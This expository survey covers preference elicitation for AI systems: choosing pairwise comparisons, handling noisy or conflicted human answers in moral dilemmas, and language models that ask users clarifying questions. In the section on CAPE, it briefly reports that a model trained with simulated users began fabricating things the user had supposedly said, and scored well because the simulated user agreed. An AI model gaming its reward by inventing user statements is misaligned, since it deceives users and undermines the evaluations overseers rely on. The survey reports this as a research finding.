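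A learner that only has to find one good answer for one person can ask even fewer questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, which generates 20 answers to a request, or 40 images, and asks the user to compare two at a time. Each comparison is between the current favourite and the candidate that could beat it by the most under some reward function that fits the user's choices so far. When no candidate could beat the favourite by more than a set amount, UserAlign returns the favourite.

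The researchers recruited 960 people online to ask for something like a dinner suggestion or a video game hero. Some played an assigned character and others followed their own taste. Afterwards they compared the system's choice with the model's default answer. The table shows how often they preferred the system's choice:

| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, assigned character | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
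| Food, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, assigned character | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

A random answer from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so even ten random comparisons helped a lot. UserAlign's advantage was smallest for people judging images by their own taste, where its 3.2-point lead was within the margin of error. An assigned character ("loves timeless heroes with a hint of retro charm") probably gives people a more definite standard than their own taste does.

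### Near-ties, wide gaps or random pairs

Zhao and Jun's rule favours pairs whose winner is unclear. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead recommend pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other, chosen from the answers of 30 language models to each request. They do this because earlier work suggests that a language model learns more from the difference in quality between two answers than from the absolute quality of either. With as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, their datasets matched or beat those built by fixed recipes. Their rules also outperformed one that picks the pair with the most uncertain winner.

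The two studies are hard to compare because Zhao and Jun learned a score from recorded human choices on fixed pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues created new pairs, had a large language model judge them and trained whole models on the judged pairs. Answers from 30 models of very different sizes also include some wide gaps in quality, which a single model's answers may not.

This may be why Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model from comparisons without a separate reward model. Both answers in each pair came from the model in training. Their selection rule first picked the requests on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The rule gave no consistent gain over random pairs, even with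 OpenAI's GPT-5 models as judges, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers were already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

The rule did help in one fragile case. When the small model Gemma-2B was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful answers, its average score on general ability tests fell by 9.6 points under one judge, with large differences between runs. The score did not fall with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection rule, and earlier results for that type of rule were mixed. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that an earlier method of the same kind worked well on a Gemma model but did worse than random selection on Llama-2.

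The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The team chose comparisons by how much they would reveal about the reward. They also updated the reward model and the language model as answers arrived and changed the training signal, so the choice of comparisons accounts for only part of the reduction. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

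In these studies, a language model or a reward model usually supplied the labels. Twenty times more computing per round is expensive if a program can supply each label for a fraction of a cent, but it may be worthwhile if each label takes a doctor several minutes.

### Picking from four, and ranking

An annotator can also give several comparisons at once by picking one item from a list or ranking the list, as in the word tasks that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed. To learn from such answers, the researchers extend the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that an annotator picks an item is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the score of each item shown. If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator picks the top item 67% of the time. A ranking is a series of such picks, each from the items that remain. After picking the top item, the annotator picks the middle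 one next 73% of the time, so the chance of ranking all three in order of score is 49%.

The richer questions have more possible answers, so each answer can give more information. A plain label has two possible answers and gives at most 1 bit. Picking one of four words and labelling it has eight, which gives at most 3 bits. Ranking four words and marking where the positive ones end has 120, which gives at most 6.9 bits.

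Choosing the words well helped with each format. With random words, the learner needed more than 2,000 labels, about 700 picks or 315 rankings to reach 75% accuracy, roughly one and a half times as many as with chosen words. Selecting questions by bits of information per second cut total answering time by more than 57% compared with chosen labels alone. In a test on landscape photographs, the learner did not reach 65% accuracy within 2,000 labels, but it did with roughly 400 to 900 picks or rankings. The respondents were again simulated, and the researchers timed people only on words. To rank four long chatbot answers, a person would have to read and remember all of them.

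The extra information is also easy to overcount. A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise comparisons, but there are only 24 possible orders, which carry at most 4.6 bits. A reward model that treats the six comparisons as independent will be overconfident. A mediocre answer can also look good next to three bad ones, but Martín-Urcelay and colleagues assume that an item's label does not depend on the others beside it, which they acknowledge may not always be accurate.

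### When people do not answer as the formula predicts

Bıyık and colleagues write that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the human. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people make random errors, that they make more of them when two answers are closer in score, and that each choice is independent of the others. The learner also assumes realizability, meaning that one of its candidate rewards matches what the person wants.

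People also make mistakes on easy pairs, for example by clicking the wrong button. In the table of long and short answers, the useful pair was worth 0.72 bits, but it is worth only 0.42 if the user clicks wrongly one time in ten. Because the learner doesn't account for these slips, a single one lowers its probability for the right candidate from 50% to 5% instead of 14%. Information gain is especially vulnerable to slips because it favours pairs that the formula rates as easy. Volume removal asks more questions about near-ties, where a slip does little harm because either answer would change the learner's probabilities only slightly.

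UserAlign goes further and treats every answer as correct. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session. Each choice removes all the rewards that disagree with it, so UserAlign needs few questions. But a mistaken answer can permanently remove the right reward. If later answers contradict it, no candidate may be left, and UserAlign then falls back on the single best-fitting reward. With only one reward, there is nothing left to compare, so the system stops and returns the output that scores highest under that reward.

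Xie and colleagues' batch cutting allows for false answers. The learner asks ten questions at a time. If the designer expects at most 20% of the answers to be false, it keeps every candidate that agrees with at least eight of the ten. The researchers proved that the right reward always survives as long as no batch contains more false answers than allowed. They tested this on simulated robots, with a program that answered according to the true reward and then flipped some answers in each batch. The scores below measure how well the robot performed its task:

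| Task | With the true reward | Bradley-Terry baseline, no false answers → 30% false | Batch cutting, no false answers → 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 149 | 143 → 43 | 138 → 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 → 277 | 459 → 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 107 → 69 | 135 → 107 |

In these runs, the designers set the allowance to the true share of false answers. In a separate test on the walking task with 20% false answers, an allowance of 30% made little difference, but an allowance of zero sharply reduced performance.

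Real mistakes are spread unevenly across batches. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false, 32% of batches will contain more than two false answers. Allowing two false answers per batch would then keep the right reward on the list through ten batches only 2% of the time. Allowing five raises this to 94%, but a candidate can then stay on the list by matching half of the answers, which random guessing would do on average. The robots may still behave well if a reward close to the right one stays on the list.

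Errors that all favour the same kind of answer are harder to deal with. If an annotator prefers longer answers whatever they contain, every selection rule will lead the learner to a reward for length, and a more efficient rule will get there sooner. Du and colleagues found that biased AI judges cause the same problem. If the bias changed only two judgements in ten, batch cutting would keep the right reward, but it would also keep the reward for length, which agrees with all ten.

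Repeated questions can make the learner overconfident when errors are persistent. Suppose it is deciding whether a gap of 1 favours one answer or the other. Five identical choices raise its probability for the chosen answer to 99.3%. If the person would have made the same choice every time, only the first choice is informative, and the probability should still be 73%. Volume removal and information gain both treat a repeated pair as new evidence. The version of Zhao and Jun's method with a full guarantee ends by asking all of its questions a second time, because the proof needs answers to questions that the learner did not choose in response to those same answers. The proof also assumes that the answers are independent, so the guarantee no longer applies if the annotator just repeats her earlier choices.

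Finally, the right reward may not be among the candidates. Suppose a user wants short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones, but every candidate has a single weight for length that applies to all questions. Some of her choices raise the weight and others lower it, so it settles near zero. Her choices about length then look random under the formula, although she had a reason for each one.

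The selection rules react differently to this. Under information gain, the learner gives each outcome of a comparison between long and short answers a 50% chance, expects to gain 0 bits, and stops asking about them. Under volume removal, it may keep asking because comparisons with unpredictable outcomes score highest, but no outcome can teach it the distinction. A rule aimed at the decision stops as soon as the remaining candidates agree on which answer to give. If the chatbot only handles simple questions, that answer may be right even though the reward is wrong. UserAlign's strict elimination would eventually remove every candidate, which would indicate that something is wrong, but a careless click can produce the same result.

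A developer can look for such problems by setting aside some randomly chosen comparisons and checking the reward model's predictions against them. In this example, the model would predict that the user picks the long answer half the time, and across all the questions she might do exactly that. The developer would see the mistake only by checking the simple and hard questions separately. Such mistakes are even harder to find when the user is torn between two priorities, because her choice does not show what she gave up.

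## Moral choices by people who hold several priorities

Some researchers who want AI systems to help with moral decisions collect the same kind of choices that are used to train reward models. In a common example, a person reads about two patients and says which should get the only available kidney. One patient might gain more years of life while the other has children or has waited longer, so the person choosing often has to weigh one priority against another.

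Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that choosing such questions adaptively relies on three assumptions: the person's preferences stay the same throughout, regardless of question order; the learner's candidate rules include one close to hers; and her answers contain only limited noise. Because moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all three, the researchers simulated respondents who violated them.

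Most of these respondents scored each patient by adding up between 3 and 15 features, with random weights, and chose the patient with the higher score. After 5 to 50 comparisons, the researchers tested the learner's estimate on 1,000 new pairs. One learner chose its questions by expected information gain, another asked about the pair closest to a tie, and a third picked pairs at random. The table compares information gain with random questions:

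| What the simulated respondent did | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Kept the same weights and made no mistakes | Better |
| Changed its weights early, with 5 features | Better again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed its weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Similar or worse |
| Used if-then rules, which the learner could not represent | Slightly better with many features, similar or worse with few |
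| Used features that the learner could not see | Smaller lead as more features were missing |
| Made random errors, mostly on close calls | Better |
| Varied its weights from one question to the next | Similar, unless the variation was small |

A change of mind makes the earlier answers misleading for every learner, but an adaptive learner has also used them to decide what to ask next. Both adaptive learners recovered and beat random questions when the respondent went from ten features to its four most important ones, but often did not when it kept only one feature or switched to unrelated weights.

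The noise results probably differ because the selection rule is designed for errors on close calls. If the weights a person gives her priorities vary, she can give two confident answers that contradict each other, and the learner treats both as strong evidence.

Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving less weight to early answers or adding more kinds of rule to the list. A designer has to know which problem to expect, because discounting early answers helps if the person has changed her mind but wastes data if she has not.

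### When the same question comes back

People sometimes change their answers when they face the same moral choice again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make 60 choices a day about which patient should get a kidney, for up to ten days, with six of the choices repeated every day. In the larger of two studies, the 52 people analysed gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three divisive pairs.

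People were least consistent when their own weights, estimated from all their choices, gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern, and the adaptive learner performed well despite it in the simulations. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, since people took longer when their answers differed from their usual choice.

There was also some sign that the weight people gave each priority changed from day to day. The researchers trained a separate model on each day's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Models of a simulated respondent who always applied one fixed rule agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers are too few to learn a rule exactly. Limited data could therefore account for about 11 of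 the 20 points of disagreement within one person.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions. People whose answers to repeated questions were fairly consistent tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, much like the simulated respondents who dropped features. If they were getting tired, a developer should trust their earlier answers, but if they were working out what mattered to them, the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

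None of these studies tested whether adaptive questions change people's answers. The simulated respondents changed their weights after a fixed number of questions, whatever the questions were about. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, respondents answered questions about workplaces, policing and warfare in random order, and a topic's position affected some answers. The preference for government authority was significantly stronger in the second and third topics than in the first, and the preference for international governance was stronger in the third. The importance people gave to safety did not change significantly.

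The survey could measure these effects because it randomized the question order. An adaptive learner instead chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. Someone who first chooses the patient with children may then get several questions about children, start to give children more weight, and appear to confirm the learner's first guess. A designer could check for this by asking a few fixed questions at the beginning and end, and by giving some people random questions for comparison.

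### A priority that no single choice reveals

Even a person who never changes her mind can mislead the learner. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe someone who judges whole decision rules by several weighted priorities, each of which ranks all the possible rules. Some priorities, such as "save the patient who would gain most", can be applied to one case at a time. Others, such as "give every group a fair share", depend on what the rule does in all the other cases.

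Suppose a hospital network gets one dose of a scarce drug in January and another in February. Each month, one patient in the city hospital and one in the rural hospital need it equally. The director mainly wants both hospitals to get a dose, and this priority has a weight of 0.9. She also has a slight wish to favour the city, where her family lives, with a weight of 0.1. She could adopt four rules:

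| January, February | Equal shares | Family (share of doses to the city) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, city | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| City, rural | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Rural, city | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Rural, rural | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner asks who should get the January dose. If the February dose will go to the rural hospital, equal shares favours the city for the January dose. If the February dose will go to the city, equal shares favours the rural hospital by the same amount. The director doesn't know which will happen, so these two considerations cancel and only her family priority decides her answer. She leans towards the city, and does so again for the same reason when the learner asks about February. The learner concludes that both doses should go to the city, a rule that scores 0.10 when a score of 0.95 was possible.

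Flanigan and Si proved that when a priority cancels out like this in every question, the person's answers are the same as if she did not hold it. Collecting more comparisons or analysing them better does not help. Testing the learner's model on held-out comparisons would not reveal the missing priority either, because the model predicts her answers correctly.

If a priority does not cancel out completely, the learner can infer it wrongly. Suppose the director's only priority is a 60:40 split in favour of the city, and she scores a rule by the squared distance of each hospital's share from its target. One dose each comes closest, scoring −0.02. Two doses for the city score −0.32, and two for the rural hospital score −0.72. If the February dose goes to the rural hospital, giving January's to the city gains 0.70. If February's goes to the city, giving January's to the rural hospital gains only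 0.30. Giving the dose to the city therefore scores higher on average in each month, so a learner that treats the months separately gives the city both doses.

The argument assumes that the person gives equal consideration to everything the rule might do elsewhere. A real director might ask who got the last dose, or choose the rural hospital because she has just chosen the city. This order effect would have a good reason behind it. But a learner that treats each choice as independent would count one vote for each hospital and infer that she has no preference. If it then tossed a coin each month, consecutive doses would go to the same hospital half the time.

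In this example, one larger label question would reveal the priority: "Would you rather give both doses to the city, or one to each hospital?" With a thousand patients, few people could compare two complete allocations, so a confirmation question such as "Should each hospital get at least 40% of the doses?" is easier to answer. The learner also cannot test for the priority of equal treatment by asking about one patient alone, because it requires that two patients who differ only in, say, ethnicity get the same decision.

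### Forced to choose

The other failure in Flanigan and Si's model can happen even when every priority applies to one case at a time. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each patient separately. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence for either patient, and in conflict if there is strong evidence for both and the two totals are close.

Suppose the director gives years of life gained a weight of 0.5, time on the waiting list 0.3 and dependants 0.2. Say that she is indifferent when the total evidence is below 0.25, and in conflict when the gap is less than a quarter of the total. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to ten times the gap, the scale that Flanigan and Si use in their simulations:

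| Patients | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Her state | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gains far more years, B has waited slightly longer | 0.40 | 0.03 | Prefers A | 98% |
| A gains more years, B has waited longer and has children | 0.30 | 0.28 | In conflict | 55% |
| Almost identical | 0.02 | 0.03 | Indifferent | 48% |

The formula treats the last two pairs as the same kind of near-tie. A person might treat them very differently, and signs of conflict are common. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people talked through three kidney choices each, and found hesitation, changes of mind or other signs of difficulty in 18. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

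If people in this state have to choose, they may use a shortcut. Flanigan and Si simulated three, using choices between candidates with five features. The respondent tossed a coin, followed its most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like itself. The learner assumed Bradley-Terry errors throughout. The table shows how much worse the learned rule's decisions were than the best ones, as a share of the most that could be lost:

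| Shortcut when undecided | Average loss | Loss on the worst possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because most decisions are not close. But the estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, which matters if someone reads them as a statement of what the person values. When the respondent followed its most important priority, the learner overestimated that priority's weight by 0.13 on average. An error of that size would raise the director's weight on years gained from 0.5 to 0.63. Favouring similar candidates can also be a persistent error, since the same person may do it whenever she is torn.

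### Letting people say "I can't decide"

An undecided answer can give the learner a lot of information. Suppose the director cares only about years gained, with weight w, and waiting time, with weight 1 − w, and patient A leads on years gained by as much as patient B leads on waiting time. She is in conflict when w is between 0.375 and 0.625. If every value of w is equally likely and she reports her state truthfully, she answers "A" 37.5% of the time, "B" 37.5% and "I can't decide" 25%, which gives 1.56 bits on average. If she has to choose and tosses a coin when she is in conflict, the same question gives 0.75 bits.

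In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learner picked questions by information gain and could ask up to 100. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision (both thresholds at 0.4), the learner that accepted undecided answers got its total error in the five weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. (The largest possible error is 2.) The results after 100 questions were:

| How the learner treated indecision | Error in the weights after 100 questions |
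|---|---|
| Accepted "can't decide" and learned from it | 0.014 |
| Forced a choice | 0.16 |
| Threw away undecided answers | 0.34 |

The forced-choice learner did this badly even though its respondent took no shortcuts and always answered as the formula predicts. It had an advantage only when respondents were undecided about nearly everything. Separating "I don't mind" from "I'm torn" barely changed the speed of learning, so one extra button for both would be enough. The learner that accepted these answers also did almost as well when it had to estimate the thresholds for indecision itself.

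These respondents reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may use the extra button to avoid effort. If the director's true w is 0.8 and she presses the button because she is tired, the learner will conclude that w is probably between 0.375 and 0.625 and assign a lower probability to the right value. Shah and colleagues' learner for sequences avoids this risk because it eliminates no rules when someone answers "I can't compare them", but it also learns nothing from that answer. Flanigan and Si add that the button's benefit may be smaller when questions are chosen at random, because the adaptive learner selects a useful mixture of clear and undecided cases.

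### Asking for the priorities themselves

Flanigan and Si propose that a learner ask people for their priorities directly. The person would describe in her own words how the rule should and should not behave. The learner would turn each priority into a score for whole rules, then ask her to make comparisons to find how much weight each priority should get. It would also ask why she made each choice, add any new priority she mentions, and reinterpret her earlier answers in light of it. They argue that a rough list of her own priorities is likely to be more faithful than a formula that can't represent some of them. She could also recognise the items on the list and correct them.

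In the example of the 60:40 split, a learner that knew the director wanted a particular split would understand why she chose the city both times, and would not give the city everything. In the example of equal shares, knowing her priority would not be enough, because it cancels out of every comparison. The learner could not tell whether its weight was 0.9 or 0.1. The director would have to say how much it mattered or compare complete allocations.

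The person would also have to decide what her words mean. Suppose there are 40 doses for 60 patients in the city and 20 at the rural hospital. A "fair share" could mean 20 doses for each hospital, or 30 for the city and 10 for the rural one. Flanigan and Si accept that a person may not know which she means. A designer could show her both allocations and ask which is fairer, as Prasad and colleagues' tool does with different versions of a written request. If the learner instead asks her to approve its own wording, the false-yes rate matters again.

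She would also have to think of her priorities. Flanigan and Si assume that the most important ones come to mind most readily, but they have not tested their procedure with people. They cite research showing that people often consider only a few values unless they have to justify a decision, and that people make many moral judgments by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. A director who forgets to mention equal shares may remember them when the learner asks why she chose the city. If she says only that her family lives there, the learner cannot tell from her choices that a priority is missing.

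## Language models that question users about their preferences

Flanigan and Si's procedure needs a learner that can ask an open question, understand the answer and apply it to new cases. A language model can do all of this without anyone writing out the candidate rules beforehand. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They published a fuller version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

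GATE uses a language model in two steps. To write each question, the model receives a short description of the task, the conversation so far, and an instruction to ask whatever will reveal the most. After the last question, the model receives the whole conversation and a new case, with a prompt to estimate the probability that this user would say yes to it. Neither step keeps a version space or calculates information gain. The model selects informative questions based on what it learned from training on text.

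### Three kinds of question

Li and colleagues tested three versions, which differed only in the kind of question the model had to write:

| Version | Example | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | Would you read this article about fusion cuisine? | Answers a label question |
| Yes-or-no questions | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? | Confirms or rejects part of a rule |
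| Open questions | What are your hobbies, and why do you like them? | States part of the rule herself |

In all three versions, people could write as much as they liked, so they often answered yes-or-no questions in more detail. One person, asked whether an email address may contain subdomains or special characters, allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. Another said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes enjoyed political articles. A learner that recorded only "yes" or "no" would have lost these exceptions.

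### The study with 388 people

Each participant spent five minutes on one task with one method, and then judged a set of test cases. They said which of 16 articles they would like to read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models, wrote the questions and predicted the judgments.

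For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others labelled real news articles from a pool of 160,000, which a program either picked at random or chose for variety, by sorting the pool into 15 groups of similar articles and drawing from each group in turn. The table shows the number of participants:

| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
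| Invented cases | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Written paragraph | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Random articles from the pool | 30 | – | – |
| Varied articles from the pool | 31 | – | – |

The researchers scored each prediction by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when she said no. They calculated how much this score had improved after each minute of questioning and took the area under the curve. For example, a method that gains 0.10 in the first minute and then stays level has an area of 0.45 after five minutes, while one that climbs steadily to the same 0.10 has an area of 0.25. The measure therefore already accounts for the extra time people need to answer open questions.

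With each of the three versions of GATE, the model predicted people's judgments better than it did with no information about the person. The improvement was statistically significant except on email addresses, where it was significant only for the invented cases. Open questions did significantly better than written paragraphs on articles and email addresses, and about as well on stealing bread. On articles, they also did significantly better than both ways of labelling from the pool. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on all three tasks, although the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance.

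These results do not settle which kind of question is best, because Li and colleagues compared each version of GATE with the older methods, not with the other versions, and the groups were small. Part of GATE's advantage was speed. After the full five minutes, its predictions were still generally better, but the difference was often not significant.

Users had little time to label articles from the pool. Boecking and colleagues' users took 10.3 seconds to label a product review, and at that pace a person would label about 29 items in five minutes. Methods that learn from labels alone usually need hundreds. An answer such as "I like science but not finance" covers many articles at once, because the language model can already recognise science articles.

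### Effort, and what people forget to write

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how mentally demanding each method was. They generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and found labelling cases or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding.

*ProCompNav* (2026), a study of robots that look for a particular object, had 20 people answer both yes-or-no and open questions about the object they had in mind. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions, which took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer, against 9.25 for open ones. At those speeds, an open answer has to be as useful as about 3.4 yes-or-no answers to justify the extra time. Most people wrote too little for that, and 89% of the open answers in Korean had three words or fewer. Simulated users, played by a language model, gave long answers to the same kind of question, so a test with simulated users would have made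 open questions look better than they were.

Another weakness of writing a paragraph is that people do not notice what they have left out. The people who wrote paragraphs rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test articles, and 3.9 afterwards. On the topic of stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

For email addresses, the written paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than having no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and only a concrete case revealed an exception to that rule, when the person accepted "user@domain.edu". People also reported that GATE's questions raised points they had not considered, more so for email addresses and stealing bread than for articles.

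### Reading the answers

The model that reads the conversation can also make mistakes. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o for the predictions, the results on email addresses got worse. One person had answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one dot after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu", which GPT-4o had predicted they would reject. The researchers call the "no" a noisy answer, but the two answers are consistent if the person meant that a dot is allowed but not required. GPT-4o seems to have read "not required" as "forbidden". The warning example has a similar ambiguity, since a yes there could mean "necessary" or "exactly right".

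A model that asks questions can also get stuck on a topic. In a test with the open-weight model Mixtral, a user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model kept asking about it for more than ten questions, despite instructions to seek breadth. When the user finally asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read any articles about how running can build resilience, for example in a post-apocalyptic scenario. Overall, its questions still worked about as well as GPT-4's. In earlier trials with free conversation, the models sometimes repeated themselves or lost track of the task, so the study restricted each session to one kind of question.

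Keswani and colleagues' work raised the worry that adaptive questions might change what people want. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the share of people who said yes to each test case after GATE and after writing a paragraph, and found no difference. This comparison would detect a shift in one direction shared by many people, but it would miss questions strengthening each person's own first answers, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

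They also tried replacing the participants with simulated respondents. A language model received a short description, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons, and answered in character. The methods that did best with these respondents generally also did best with people in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the one about stealing bread. In that task, each character followed a single moral theory, such as Kant's ethics, whereas Flanigan and Si's interviews suggest that real people are often torn between priorities. This mismatch matters for the studies below because nearly all of them used simulated users.

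### Keeping explicit probabilities

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system called CAPE that keeps explicit probabilities for a user's preferences and updates them after each answer. A language model that only reads the conversation does not provide a measure of certainty about each preference. CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together.

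Suppose that half of all users like casual answers and half like formal ones. Among casual users, 90% want a conversational tone and 80% want humour. Among formal users, 10% want each. Before any questions, a new user has a 45% chance of wanting humour. If she says she wants a conversational tone, the chance that she is a casual user rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that she wants humour rises to 73%, although nobody has asked her about humour.

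The same figures can be used to choose which question to ask. Asking about tone gives 0.53 bits of information about which kind of user she is, and asking about humour gives 0.40. If half of each group wants metric units, asking about units reveals that preference but gives 0 bits about the others. CAPE uses a regression model instead of two fixed groups, but it chooses questions on the same principle.

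Bose and colleagues tested it on questions in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, with 50 simulated users for each problem. A user might care about only two to four of the 15 features on CAPE's list, and CAPE could ask about five. A separate language model then wrote an answer to fit the predicted profile. The scores run from 0 for an answer that ignores the user to 100 for one written with her full profile, and the table averages them over the four subjects:

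| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25 |
| The same model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 69 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 76 |
| CAPE | 5 | 81 |

Asking five well-chosen questions added only about five points over giving everyone the average. The trained language model did worse than the average, and on the mathematics problems it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. For CAPE, learning which preferences go together mattered more than choosing questions well. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones, but without learning which preferences go together, even a long series of questions barely improved on the average.

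The simulated users also made the test easier, because their preferences came from the kinds of feature on CAPE's list and the realizability assumption therefore held. A real user who wants something no earlier user wanted would get answers fitted to the nearest known pattern. Bose and colleagues add that real users may be inconsistent or change their minds, which the study did not test.

Training with simulated users can also teach a model to rely on their false confirmations. When the researchers let the simulated users elaborate on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user agreed with these inventions, and the model scored well.

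*VISTA* (2026) applies similar ideas to people's values. After each survey answer, it updates a probability distribution over the person's values. It then estimates, for each remaining question, how much the answer would reveal about the particular responses it will later have to predict. A question that would reveal a lot about someone's values but nothing about those responses scores low, as it would under the decision-focused rules for comparing answers. *VISTA* can stop earlier for some people than for others, depending on how informative their answers have been.

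### Training a model to ask under a limit

Another approach is to train the model that asks the questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask people about pictures they want an image generator to make. They value a question by how much its answer is likely to improve the final picture. Asking about the kind of wood in a table would have little value for a picture of a family at breakfast, but more if the picture were for a furniture catalogue.

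The researchers created practice requests by removing up to 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs and having a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The model being trained questioned a simulated user, who knew the full description but volunteered nothing beyond the answers. It then wrote its own description and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. It made 32 attempts at each request and learned from how each compared with the group's average, so details that every attempt could guess from the request alone earned no credit.

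With simulated users who answered every question, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details and the untrained one recovered 28%. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered about 14% and the untrained one about 15%, so training had improved the model's questions and not its guessing.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, each of whom described six photographs. In each round, the participant wrote a request, answered as many of up to 15 questions as she liked, and received one picture. The models took turns, three rounds each:

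| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and got closer matches in less time. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so counting only the questions would overstate the saving. The trained model also seemed to ask fewer yes-or-no questions. Its gains in similarity were small, and the study did not measure whether people liked the pictures better.

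Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew what they wanted and only had to convey it. Someone working out her views on stealing bread has a harder task, and this study does not show that the trained questions would help her.

M R and colleagues had programmed some simulated users to lose patience after a random number of questions, but real people in the human study stopped earlier with the better questioner, perhaps because they felt they had said enough. Training with impatient simulated users brought no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details.

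Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, created their training data in a similar way. They took a complete profile of someone's taste in films and deleted one item at a time, starting with the most specific. For each deletion, a large model wrote a question that would recover the item. A smaller model trained to ask the right question for each incomplete profile learned to go from general to specific, asking about genres and decades first, then directors, and only later special effects. With up to ten questions, the rebuilt profiles' overlap with the originals rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording.

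All the users in that study were simulated, and the choice of simulator affected the result. When an off-the-shelf language model played the user, it sometimes failed to find answers that were in the profile, which made the same questioner look worse. *TO-GATE* (2025) also trained a questioner on conversations generated by GPT-4, penalizing ineffective questions. The paper acknowledges that real elicitation could differ somewhat.

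### When the candidates come from a language model

CAPE could calculate information gain because it had a fixed list of features. *BED-LLM* (2025) has no such list. It represents a user's taste in films as an unknown paragraph of text and uses a language model to estimate how much each possible question would reveal about it. In a test with 200 simulated users, another language model rated its film recommendations higher than those from a language model that asked whatever seemed useful, and higher than those from a version that chose the question with the least predictable answer.

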